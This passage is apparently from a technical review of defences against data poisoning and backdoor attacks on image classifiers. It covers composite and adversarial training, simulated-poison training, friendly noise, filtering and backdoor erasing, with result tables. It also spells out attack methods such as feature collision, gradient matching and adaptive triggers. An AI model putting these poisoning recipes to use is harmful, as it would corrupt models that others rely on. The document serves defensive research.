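Composite training was the only defence that kept every backdoor's success rate below 6%. It lowered clean accuracy by 12.8 points, so a defender with some trustworthy data might prefer neural attention distillation, which lowered it by about half as much. On CIFAR-100, composite training reduced the mean success rate from 97.85% to 5.46%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.89% to 56.18%, and one blended trigger still worked 22.88% of the time.

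The journal version uses larger budgets, 0.05 for the distortion and 4/255 for the L∞ attack, and recovers some clean accuracy by mixing a little random perturbation into each attack. When the mix was 10% random, clean accuracy rose by one or two points and the backdoors remained ineffective, but at 40% the defence usually failed. Composite training also left some backdoor behaviour at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, and the striped trigger's success rate stayed above 10%.

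An attacker who knows about the defence could design a trigger to survive it. Gao and colleagues simulated such an attacker by optimising the poisoned images against an adversarially trained network. The backdoor succeeded less than 3% of the time against L∞ training at 8/255. But its success rate against ordinary training was only 48.68% with its largest budget, so the attack was weak even without the defence. The victim used L∞ training, so the test did not cover the composite method.

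### Excess capacity

Gao and colleagues' work is experimental. Manoj and Blum (2021) take a theoretical approach in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They argue that a model can learn a backdoor only if it has capacity left over after learning the real task.

We can illustrate this by giving the two-pixel classifier from earlier sections a third pixel that is black in every ordinary picture, so that the score becomes 2x₁ − x₂ + w₃x₃. Since x₃ is 0 in ordinary pictures, w₃ doesn't affect their scores or the classifier's accuracy on them. An attacker can exploit this by adding pictures of dogs with x₃ = 1 and the label "parrot" to the training data. Setting w₃ to −3 fits them all, because 2x₁ − x₂ is at most 2, so any picture with the trigger scores at most −1.

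Manoj and Blum measure how much room a type of model has to learn backdoors with a quantity they call memorisation capacity. It is the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that such a model could label however the attacker likes while still classifying ordinary data perfectly. If the capacity is at least 1 for the sets that the attacker's triggers can produce, a backdoor attack exists. If it is 0, no attack can meet their definition of success. For linear classifiers whose data varies in only s of d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s when the trigger can be any added pattern.

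The theorems cover two-class problems with dirty labels and assume that some available model classifies all the clean data correctly. Under those assumptions, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share can be tiny.

Adversarial training can remove the spare capacity if the trigger lies within its budget. Suppose the trigger only brightens the third pixel to 0.3. To lower the score by 3 as before, w₃ has to be −10. A defender with a budget of 0.3 can then brighten the third pixel of every clean dog picture by 0.3, which also lowers the picture's score by 3. The network can no longer fit the labels of both the attacked dogs and the mislabelled ones. Training either removes the backdoor or leaves the network with a high loss under attack.

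Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this result. If the defender has enough data and can find the true minimum of the adversarial loss, training either produces a classifier that resists the backdoor or leaves a loss high enough to reveal that the data is corrupt. They suggest inspecting the dataset when the loss is unexpectedly high.

They tried this on MNIST with a faint X in the top-left corner as the trigger. It changed each pixel by at most 0.3, and the poisoned digits had wrong labels. The defender used 40-step PGD with the same budget of 0.3. These are the results when the target class was 0:

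| Poisoned share of the data | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, PGD training | Training error under attack, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% |

Results for other target digits were similar. The rising training error would warn a defender of heavy poisoning, but at 5% poisoning it is only four points above the clean value, so a defender would need a good idea of the expected error to notice. Poisoning is also unusually easy to detect this way on MNIST, because networks can reach low error under attack on it. It would be harder to detect on CIFAR-10, where training error under attack is high even with clean data.

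### Why the studies disagree

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a 2024 paper on watermarks and adversarial defences, summarises earlier work as showing that models made robust to some adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites Weng and colleagues among others. The summary is right for clean-label patches and L∞ training, but the other combinations gave different results:

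| Study | Trigger | Labels | Defender's attack | Success, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | 3×3 patch | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | 3×3 patch | Clean | Spatial, 0.025 | 100% → 3.03% |
| Gao and colleagues | Blended cartoon | Dirty | L∞, 4/255 | 98.47% → 4.56% |
| Manoj and Blum | Faint X (MNIST) | Dirty | L∞, 0.3 | 100% → at most 5% |

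A rough calculation explains much of the pattern. In a linear model, the fraction of a trigger's effect that the defender's attack can reproduce is the attack's budget divided by the size of the trigger's changes. For Manoj and Blum's X, that fraction is 1, so the attack can reproduce the whole trigger. A blended trigger with α = 0.1 changes a typical pixel by about 0.05, so an attack with a budget of 4/255 can reproduce about a third of its effect. For a checkerboard patch on a grey corner, an attack with a budget of 8/255 can reproduce a sixteenth, so a network can respond strongly to the patch with little increase in its loss under attack.

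*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) tested its own attack and seven earlier ones with triggers of at most 16/255, twice the defender's budget of 8/255. Under adversarial training and the other defences it tried, success rates mostly fell to around 10%, although clean accuracy fell too. Its own attack had succeeded 93% of the time against ordinary training. Clean labels therefore don't make a backdoor resistant to L∞ adversarial training if the trigger's changes are small. The attack withstood the defence better when the attacker took that defence into account while making the trigger.

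The labels matter more for patches. Weng and colleagues told a reviewer that dirty-label patches had similar success rates with ordinary and adversarial training. This is probably because only the trigger connects a picture of a dog to the label "parrot", so any network that fits the picture has to learn the trigger. With clean labels, an ordinary network can recognise the parrot and ignore the patch. Adversarial training removes some of the features that made this easy, so the patch becomes more useful for predicting the label.

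None of this explains why the patch stopped working at 16/255 in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because even at that budget the attack can reproduce only an eighth of the patch.

### Newer backdoors

No one appears to have replicated the main experiments of Weng and colleagues or Gao and colleagues in 2025 or 2026. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) repeats Manoj and Blum's MNIST figures but does not retest them.

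Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested adversarial training against a new clean-label backdoor called Grond. Its trigger is an almost invisible pattern, computed in advance with an adversarial attack, that carries features of the target class. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had little effect on two of three networks:

| Network | Success rate, no defence | Success rate, adversarial training |
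|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.04% | 89.69% |
| VGG16 | 90.10% | 85.78% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.07% | 64.30% |

L∞ training usually stops faint triggers spread over the whole image, but it doesn't stop Grond. One possible reason is that Grond's trigger contains real features of the target class, which an adversarially trained network may still use. But the attacker also controls training and adjusts the network's weights to hide the backdoor, so the result isn't a test of poisoned data alone.

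Attackers also need far less poison than the early experiments used. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label trigger that lightens and darkens alternate pixels across the whole image by at most 10/255. Against ordinary training, poisoning 20 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.04% of the training set, gave a success rate of 95.72%, and poisoning a single image gave 74.41%. Weng and colleagues had poisoned 2,500 images in their main CIFAR-10 experiment. Composite training was least effective when attackers poisoned 5% or more of the data, but the checkerboard attack needs far less than that. By the arithmetic above, a budget of 8/255 could reproduce most of the checkerboard's effect, so L∞ training would be a natural defence to try against it.

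## Targeted poisoning and training on simulated poisons

A targeted poisoner wants the model to misclassify one chosen test image. The risk bound that covers availability poisoning doesn't protect against this because it limits only the average error, and one more mistake on a test set of 10,000 images raises the error rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Ordinary adversarial training still stops some of these attacks, but it lowers accuracy on clean data a lot. A variant that trains on simulated poisons lowers it less.

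### Feature collision

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) attacked transfer learning, in which the victim reuses an existing network, freezing the early layers and retraining only the last one. The frozen layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer separates the classes with a straight boundary in feature space.

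The attacker picks a target image t, such as a photograph of a dog, and a base image b, such as a parrot. The poison p is the image that minimises

‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

where f gives an image's features. The first term moves the poison's features towards the target's, and the second keeps the poison looking like the base image. The constant β sets the balance between them. A person who sees p labels it "parrot". During retraining, the boundary moves to put p on the parrot side, and the target usually ends up there too because its features are nearly the same.

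Shafahi and colleagues tested this on an Inception v3 network retrained to tell dogs from fish. They attacked 1,099 test images in separate runs, using one poison image each time, and every attack succeeded. Test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The task favored the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit only 1,801 training images.

The attack is harder if the victim retrains every layer. Training can then change the early layers so that the poison's features again resemble those of other parrots, and the decision boundary hardly moves. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, to reach success rates of up to 60%. Two later attacks, convex polytope and Bullseye Polytope, surround the target's features with those of several poisons.

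### Gradient matching

A victim who trains from scratch has no fixed features for the attacker to aim at. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, imitate a gradient instead. An attacker who controlled the labels could simply add the target to the training set with the wrong label, and training would move the weights to fit it. Without that control, the attacker can craft correctly labelled images that move the weights in the same direction. The attack minimises

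1 − cos(∇J(θ, t, wrong label), Σ ∇J(θ, poison, correct label))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, and both gradients are with respect to the weights θ.

In the two-pixel classifier with the score 2x₁ − x₂, the weight gradient for any picture labelled "parrot" is a positive multiple of its pixels. If the target is the dog picture (0.5, 0.3), the attacker wants poisons whose gradients point in that direction. A parrot picture (0.2, 0.6) has a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the target, and changing each pixel by 0.1, to (0.3, 0.5), raises it to 0.88. With a learning rate of 1, one training step on the altered parrot lowers the dog's score by 0.16, compared with 0.13 for the original. In this model a poison can match the gradient only by looking more like the target, but in a deep network the gradient also depends on the features in every layer, so barely noticeable changes can be enough to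 match it.

The attacker trains one clean network, freezes it, and optimises the poisons for 250 steps from each of eight random starts. The victim's random crops and flips can disrupt the match, and they cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%. The rate recovered to 91.25% when the attacker applied similar crops and flips while making the poisons.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and changes of at most 16/255, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. In the same setting, the Bullseye Polytope objective succeeded 3.75% of the time and feature collision 1.25%. On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned and changes of up to 8/255.

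### Ordinary adversarial training

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, reported what they believed was the first evidence that adversarial training resists poisoning. They trained networks on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned them on 500 more, including five convex polytope poisons. When the first stage used adversarial training with 20-step PGD and perturbations of up to 8/255, 98.6% of the attacks failed, although all of them had worked against ordinary networks. Average clean accuracy fell from about 94% to 85.2%.

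This was a fairly easy test, because discarding a random tenth of the fine-tuning images stopped a third of the attacks. Peri and colleagues also tested a defence that needs less computation. It removes any image whose label differs from those of its nearest neighbours in feature space. This stopped every attack and left accuracy at 93.9%.

Geiping and colleagues ran a harder test in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021). They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with Bullseye Polytope, allowed changes of up to 16/255, and retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-18. The attack always succeeded against ordinary training. Adversarial training with 5-step PGD and changes of up to 8/255 reduced its success rate to 5%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.97% to 77.80%. Doubling the limit used in training gave no further protection and lowered accuracy to 58.98%.

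A smaller budget preserves accuracy but may not stop the poison. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022), gradient matching succeeded 60% of the time against adversarial training and 75% against ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points, to 92.03%, which suggests that the training budget was small. Geiping and colleagues found that a poisoner can overcome small budgets by adding adversarial noise while making the poison. This helps the poisoner only if the defender's budget is smaller than the poisoner's.

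### Simulating poisons in each batch

Adversarial training changes an image to raise the loss on that same image. A targeted poisoner changes one image to alter the prediction for another. Geiping and colleagues therefore replaced the test-time attack in adversarial training with a poisoning attack. They call the method poison immunity. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and split it at random. Each image joins the "poison" group with probability s and the "target" group otherwise.
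2. Give the targets a wrong label for the purposes of the attack. For gradient matching, this is the most common label in the poison group.
3. Run about five steps of the poisoning attack on the poison group, within the budget ε, so that training on those images would push the targets towards the wrong label.
4. Put the two groups back together with their correct labels, and update the weights.

With a batch of 128 and s = 0.75, about 96 images act as poisons and 32 as targets. The targets are surrogates because the defender doesn't know which image a real attacker has chosen. All the targets share one wrong label because real gradient-matching poisons all come from the class that the attacker wants the model to predict. If each target had a random wrong label, the targets' gradients would largely cancel out.

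Five steps can be enough, although the original attack used 250, because the defender attacks the victim's own network in its current state, while a real poisoner has to work on a surrogate network. Five steps are also a compromise to limit running time.

### Why a poisoning attack can serve as a defence

At test time, the attacker changes the input and the defender changes the weights. In data poisoning, both can change the training images. Geiping and colleagues write the contest as

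min over xₚ of max over Δ of J(θ(xₚ + Δ), t, wrong label)

The attacker chooses the poisoned images xₚ, and the defender adds a change Δ. Training on the sum gives the weights θ(xₚ + Δ). The attacker tries to make the trained model give the target the wrong label, and the defender tries to prevent this. Since both sides act on the same sum, any algorithm that approximates the attacker's problem can also approximate the defender's.

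The defender doesn't know the poison and so can't subtract it. The algorithm instead prepares for many possible targets by drawing new ones from every batch. It only approximates the contest described above, and it has no guarantee like the risk bound for availability poisoning. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Geiping and colleagues showed that ordinary adversarial training is the special case of a similar objective in which the simulated attack raises each image's own loss.

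Some familiar kinds of data augmentation are special cases too. If the simulated attack is a watermark that blends 10% of a dog picture into 90% of a parrot picture, the result is the image that mixup would produce with the same proportions. Standard mixup also blends the two labels, whereas the algorithm leaves them unchanged. If the simulated attack pastes a plain grey patch on the images, the method becomes cutout.

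### Results by attack

The tests train victim models in three ways. "Transfer" retrains only the last layer, "fine-tuning" starts from a trained network and retrains every layer, and "from scratch" starts with random weights. Each entry gives the attack's success rate, followed by clean accuracy where the study reports it clearly. The last column shows results for training on simulated versions of the same attack, with s = 0.75.

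| Attack and victim | Study | Standard training | Adversarial training | Differentially private training | Simulated poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, from scratch | Geiping and colleagues | 90%; 92.01% | – | – | 0%; 88.32% |
| Gradient matching, from scratch | Liu and colleagues | 75%; 93.50% | 60%; 92.03% | 5%; 75.70% | 0%; 91.29% |
| MetaPoison, from scratch | Geiping and colleagues | 69.5%; 86.11% | – | – | 10%; 81.34% |
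| Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | Geiping and colleagues | 80%; 91.93% | – | – | 0%; 88.49% |
| Bullseye Polytope, transfer | Geiping and colleagues | 100%; 91.97% | 5%; 77.80% | 85%; 69.78% | 10%; 88.64% |
| Feature collision, transfer | Geiping and colleagues | 100% | – | – | 15% |
| Convex polytope, transfer | Geiping and colleagues | 90% | – | – | 40% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor, transfer | Geiping and colleagues | 55.6%; 86.07% | – | – | 24.8%; 86.44% |

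MetaPoison makes its poison by simulating a few of the victim's training steps. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses a visible patch at test time but changes the training images only faintly.

In the one direct comparison at a known budget, on Bullseye Polytope, training on simulated poisons protected about as well as ordinary adversarial training and kept accuracy nearly 11 points higher. Most of the attack success rates come from 20 trials, so 5% and 10% differ by one success. Even zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

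Geiping and colleagues made the attacks adaptive where they could. The attacker knew the defence and its settings, and made the poison on a network trained in the same way. For transfer and fine-tuning, the attacker had the victim's exact starting network. Simulating the defence's changes while making the poison weakened the attack, because it became too hard to optimise. The MetaPoison result is an exception, because its ready-made poisons for ten targets were created without accounting for the defence.

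Training against one poisoning attack can protect against others. Training against gradient matching reduced the success rates of feature collision and Bullseye Polytope to 0% in the transfer setting, and that of the hidden-trigger backdoor to 3.3%. In the fine-tuning setting, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 8.3% of the time.

The split, s, matters more. In the transfer setting, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 90% of the time at s = 0.25, 70% at s = 0.5 and 10% at s = 0.75. Clean accuracy fell from 91.24% to 88.64% over the same range.

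Plots of the networks' features suggest how the defence works. In an undefended network, the poisons gather around the target, and the network assigns the target to their class. In a defended network, fewer poisons reach the target, and the network assigns those that do to the target's class despite their labels, much as it would mislabelled pictures. Some protection remains if a later user retrains the last layer without any defence. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 20% of the time in that setting.

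The defence's main drawback is its running time. Training a ResNet-18 from scratch took 16 minutes without the defence and over four hours with it. In the transfer setting, training with the defence took 40 minutes, about the same as ordinary adversarial training.

### Simulated patches

Geiping and colleagues also adapted the method to patch backdoors, which ordinary adversarial training can make worse. They put a 4×4 patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and had the defender paste other patches on images in each batch:

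| Defender's patches | Success of a noisy checkerboard | Success of a Firefox logo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Optimised for each batch | 62.7% | 79.9% |
| Cut from other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% |

Noise patches protected much less against the logo than against the checkerboard. Patches cut from other pictures worked against both and barely changed clean accuracy or training time. Adding these patches and adjusting the labels to match is an existing augmentation method called CutMix. Optimising the patches took about six hours and hardly helped, so simulating a stronger attack doesn't always improve the defence.

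### Differentially private training

The clipping and noise in differentially private training limit how much any one example can change the model, so a few poisons should have little effect. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues found that using this defense to bring gradient matching's success rate below 15% reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points. Liu and colleagues reported a 5% success rate, with accuracy nearly 18 points lower.

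It did worse against Bullseye Polytope in the transfer setting, where the attack still succeeded 85% of the time at the highest noise level tested. That version clipped the gradient of a whole batch. The formal privacy guarantee normally requires clipping each example's gradient separately, so the result is weak evidence about training that meets the guarantee.

### Friendly noise

Liu and colleagues argue that effective poisons create small, sharp regions of high training loss. To make a parrot picture's gradient match that of a mislabelled dog picture without changing any pixel much, the attacker has to find a point where the loss changes abruptly. Only some pictures have such a point nearby. Another small change to the poisoned picture should move it away from that point, so that the gradients no longer match.

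Their defence first trains the network for about five epochs. It then looks for the largest noise n that leaves the network's output for each image x almost unchanged, by minimising

D(f(x + n), f(x)) − λ‖n‖₂

In this formula, f gives the predicted probabilities and λ sets the weight given to larger noise. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. Each pixel can change by at most 16/255. This "friendly" noise is roughly the opposite of a Carlini-Wagner example. The defender computes it once per image and adds fresh random noise of a similar size in every epoch.

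Friendly noise and training on simulated poisons both reduced the success rate of gradient matching to 0%. Clean accuracy was similar, at 91.52% with friendly noise and 91.29% with simulated poisons, but training took 37 minutes with friendly noise and four and a half hours with simulated poisons.

The optimised noise may not have been necessary. When Liu and colleagues used only uniform random noise of up to 32/255, the attack also failed every time and accuracy was 91.61%. With other kinds of random noise, accuracy was about two points lower than with the combined method. The success of uniform noise fits the idea that gradient-matching poisons are fragile, but it weakens the case for computing a perturbation for each image.

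Poisons aimed at a frozen network are harder to stop. In the transfer setting, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 35% of the time against friendly noise, and feature collision 30%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 79%. Training on simulated poisons gave lower attack success and higher clean accuracy in Geiping and colleagues' tests. Against random noise alone, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 90% of the time in those tests.

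An adaptive attacker can average over a sample of noise patterns, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomised test-time defences, even though Liu and colleagues argue that the attacker would have to allow for a prohibitive number of patterns. Liu and colleagues tried something similar with Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor attack based on gradient matching. Its success rate against the defence rose from 21.5% to 31.1% when the attacker sampled random noise while making the poison. Each figure had an uncertainty of about nine points, so the rise could be chance, but the test doesn't show that the defence resists adaptive attacks.

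### Newer tests

*Mendata* (2023) describes friendly noise with added random noise as the state of the art against clean-label poisoning. Later work has focused on cleaning the images before training. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses generative models to rework each image in many small random steps. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds each image from a fixed set of 512 learned codes, which discards much of the fine detail that poisons depend on.

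Branch and colleagues compared these methods with friendly noise on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned. Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor. Each entry again gives the attack's success rate and then clean accuracy:

| Defence | Gradient matching | Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44%; 94.84% | 46%; 89.84% | 43.95%; 94.89% |
| Friendly noise | 0%; 91.15% | 8%; 87.82% | 8.32%; 91.01% |
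| JPEG compression | 0%; 90.00% | 0%; 90.40% | 1.78%; 92.94% |
| PureGen, diffusion model | 0%; 90.93% | 0%; 91.53% | 1.64%; 90.99% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0%; 92.80% | 0%; 91.43% | 1.64%; 94.61% |

Friendly noise still stopped gradient matching, but JPEG compression protected at least as well against all three attacks and gave higher accuracy on two of them. Branch and colleagues did not test training on simulated poisons, and no one appears to have published a new test of it in 2025 or 2026.

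In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) remove poisons by comparing each training image with a small set that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. Against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching on CIFAR-10, they found at least 480 of the 500 poisons every time and kept the attacks' success rate to 5% or less, while discarding under 2% of the data. Their method needs an expert to have already identified a few of the poisons, whereas training on simulated poisons requires no verified examples.

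## Using adversarial examples to filter poisoned data or repair a model

Defenders who control the training can also use adversarial examples to find and filter out poisoned images. Someone who receives a trained model and suspects that it contains a backdoor can use adversarial examples to remove the backdoor.

### Removing images that resist an attack

Adversarial training with L∞-bounded perturbations usually stops faint triggers that cover the whole image, but not small, bright patches. In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) address this by discarding the patched images first. They found that a small perturbation changes an ordinary network's prediction for most clean images but rarely for patched ones, because the network assigns those firmly to the attacker's class.

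The three-pixel classifier from the section on backdoors behaves this way. Its score is 2x₁ − x₂ − 3x₃, and the trigger sets the third pixel to 1. A clean dog picture (0.5, 0.3, 0) scores 0.7. An attack with a budget of 0.2 can shift the score by 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 1.2, which takes it to −0.5 and changes the answer to "parrot". With the trigger, the picture scores −2.3. The attack can raise this score only to −1.1, so the answer stays "parrot".

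With the fainter trigger of 0.3 and its weight of −10, the picture again scores −2.3, but the attack can shift the score by 2.6, which is enough to change the answer. A filter that discards only resistant images would keep this one, so adversarial training would have to deal with the faint trigger.

The full method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on all the data for 20 epochs.
2. Attack every training image with five steps of BIM and a budget of 2/255.
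3. Discard the images on which the network's loss stays low.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images, using 10-step PGD and a budget of 8/255.

The filter automatically sets its threshold at the value that best separates low losses from high ones. It needs no clean data and little computation. The first three steps take about 25 gradients per image, while the 100 epochs of PGD training take about 1,100.

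Zhao and Wressnegger tested the method on seven backdoors. BadNets and Trojan add a fixed patch, and the label-consistent attack adds a patch to correctly labelled images. IAB creates a different visible pattern for each image, and SSBA a different faint one. Attackers poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, or half of the target class in the label-consistent attack. The last three columns show attack success rates:

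| Backdoor | Poison left after filtering | Filter, then ordinary training | Adversarial training alone | Filter, then adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.13% | 4.53% | 100% | 1.26% |
| Trojan | 0.06% | 1.56% | 100% | 1.44% |
| Label-consistent | 0.00% | 0.63% | 99.97% | 0.59% |
| IAB | 0.32% | 99.93% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Blended cartoon | 10.04% | 99.95% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| SSBA | 10.49% | 100% | 7.57% | 4.94% |
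| WaNet | 11.52% | 98.60% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

The filter and adversarial training fail on different backdoors, except for IAB, which succeeded against each defense alone. The filter left only about 130 IAB images, but these were enough to plant the backdoor under ordinary training. Adversarial training on the same filtered data cut the attack's success rate to 6.88%.

Adding the filter to adversarial training lowered the mean success rate from 59.19% to 3.00%. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 83.42% to 82.90%, and accuracy under PGD stayed at about 47%. The mean success rate also fell from 55.35% to 1.29% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, and from 58.21% to 1.83% on Tiny-ImageNet.

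Four other defences that need no clean data kept mean clean accuracy between 88% and 91% on CIFAR-10, because they don't use adversarial training. But each let at least one backdoor succeed more than half the time. A defender who doesn't need robustness to adversarial examples would give up roughly six to nine points of accuracy for more reliable protection.

The method did worst when the attacker poisoned 20% of the data with WaNet. The backdoor still succeeded 14.28% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to 72.17%. WaNet adds two distorted images for every poisoned one, so the attacker had altered 60% of the training set.

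Zhao and Wressnegger's tests don't cover the kind of poison that adversarial training makes more effective, such as Weng and colleagues' clean-label patches. Ordinary networks often learned those patches only weakly, so the patched images may be no harder to attack than clean ones. If so, they could pass the filter, and the adversarial training that follows could strengthen the backdoor. Zhao and Wressnegger did test a label-consistent attack, but it also perturbs the poisoned images by up to 16/255 to make the network rely on the patch. They also report no test against an attacker who knows about the defence.

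### SecureLearn

In the thesis *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, Paracha (2025) proposes a defence called SecureLearn, meant to work for neural networks as well as for decision trees and other models that don't learn by gradient descent. SecureLearn first cleans the data. It compares each example with its seven nearest neighbours and changes the label if at least 40% of them support a different one. It then deletes examples more than three standard deviations from the mean.

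The next stage, feature-oriented adversarial training, adds altered copies of examples near the decision boundary. It changes each value x according to the importance f that the model gives to that feature:

x′ = x + 0.01·sign(f·x + 0.001)

This is a weak adversarial example. Pixel values and the usual importance scores are never negative, so the sign is always positive and the formula adds 0.01 to every value. It could lower a value only if the defender had first centred the data around zero. The formula also doesn't use the label or the loss, so the change isn't chosen to make the model err.

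Paracha tested SecureLearn on Iris (150 flowers, each with four measurements) and on two sets of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. The three attacks all gave wrong labels to between 10% and 20% of the data. One chose examples at random, another added mislabelled copies of examples from one class, and the third relabelled outliers. The table shows false discovery rates, the share of a model's assignments to a class that are wrong, after random relabelling of 20% of the data:

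| Model | Iris | MNIST | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.27 → 0.07 | 0.27 → 0.17 | 0.26 → 0.09 |
| Decision tree | 0.23 → 0.11 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.34 → 0.22 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.12 → 0.03 | 0.34 → 0.28 | 0.24 → 0.20 |
| Neural network | 0.37 → 0.05 | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.16 → 0.02 |

Paracha credits these gains to the feature-oriented training, but the design doesn't separate its effect from that of the cleaning. The published algorithm always makes the altered copies from cleaned data, and Paracha reports no clear comparison that used only one stage. The cleaning probably produced most of the gains. It detected between about 45% and 100% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model, dataset and attack, whereas adding 0.01 to an example's features doesn't correct its label.

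An earlier chapter of the thesis tests FGSM training on models that diagnose skin cancer, with 10% of the data poisoned by relabelling outliers. Paracha reports that the training protected a neural network but not a support vector machine or a random forest. The neural network may not have needed much protection, since in a separate test on wireless-network data, the same attack with 20% of the data poisoned lowered the accuracy of a neural network without adversarial training by only 2.9%.

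### What an attack on a backdoored model finds

An untargeted attack on an ordinary ten-class network produces mistakes spread about evenly over the nine wrong classes, roughly 11% each. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) found that backdoored networks instead assigned more than 40% of the adversarial examples to the backdoor's target class, although the attack had no information about the trigger or the target.

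Mu and colleagues also found that the adversarial examples resembled triggered images in the features of the last convolutional layer. For WaNet, the distance between the two was 48.13 when they made the adversarial examples on a clean network and 15.85 when they made them on the backdoored one. For a blended trigger, it fell from 124.22 to 75.09.

They suggest that some neurons respond strongly to the trigger, so an attack that follows the gradient tends to activate them. For example, the three-pixel classifier's largest weight in magnitude is the −3 on the trigger pixel, so an L2 attack on a dog picture changes the three pixels in the proportions −2, 1 and 3. The cosine similarity between this change and the trigger is 0.80.

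Mu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on this similarity for linear models, and conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger. Their formula supports a weaker claim, because the guaranteed cosine similarity never exceeds about 0.38, however large the trigger and however many images the attacker poisons. That is still far above the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in a CIFAR-10 image.

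Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, report the same pattern for PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples, and for L2 and L∞ attacks. But *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* found that untargeted PGD attacks did not favour the backdoor's class. Perturbation size may explain the disagreement, since a larger change is more likely to reach the region that activates the backdoor. Mu and colleagues used different attack settings for each backdoor, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

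### Progressive backdoor erasing

If adversarial examples resemble triggered images, training on them with correct labels should teach the network to ignore the trigger. Progressive backdoor erasing fine-tunes the backdoored network on adversarial examples made from a small set of images, then on the unaltered images to restore clean accuracy. One round is enough if a clean set is available.

Without clean data, the defender starts from a random sample of the poisoned training set and repeats three steps:

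1. Repair the network with the current sample, as above.
2. Run every training image through both the original and the repaired network, and compare the two sets of logits.
3. Take the images whose logits changed least as the next sample.

The repaired network should give a different answer from the original for poisoned images but a similar one for clean images. The sample therefore becomes cleaner as the repair improves. The defender keeps only the top 10% or 20% of images in the early rounds and about 70% later.

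Mu and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and gave the methods that need clean data a set equal to 5% of the training images. SIG is a clean-label backdoor that uses faint stripes. Each entry gives the attack success rate and then clean accuracy:

| Backdoor | Before repair | Ordinary fine-tuning, clean data | Progressive erasing, clean data | Progressive erasing, no clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
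| BadNets | 100%; 94.67% | 6.53%; 85.82% | 1.09%; 94.20% | 11.30%; 94.02% |
| Blended | 100%; 94.63% | 11.31%; 87.53% | 0.93%; 93.98% | 1.16%; 93.04% |
| SIG | 98.96%; 94.81% | 4.14%; 87.34% | 1.39%; 93.35% | 1.76%; 93.56% |
| WaNet | 99.50%; 94.15% | 12.80%; 93.42% | 0.46%; 94.32% | 0.86%; 93.67% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images already removed most of each backdoor here, so the adversarial examples account only for the rest of the reduction and some of the clean accuracy. They made a much larger difference on Tiny-ImageNet, where fine-tuning left BadNets with a success rate of 99.26%, while progressive erasing with clean data reduced it to 1.65%.

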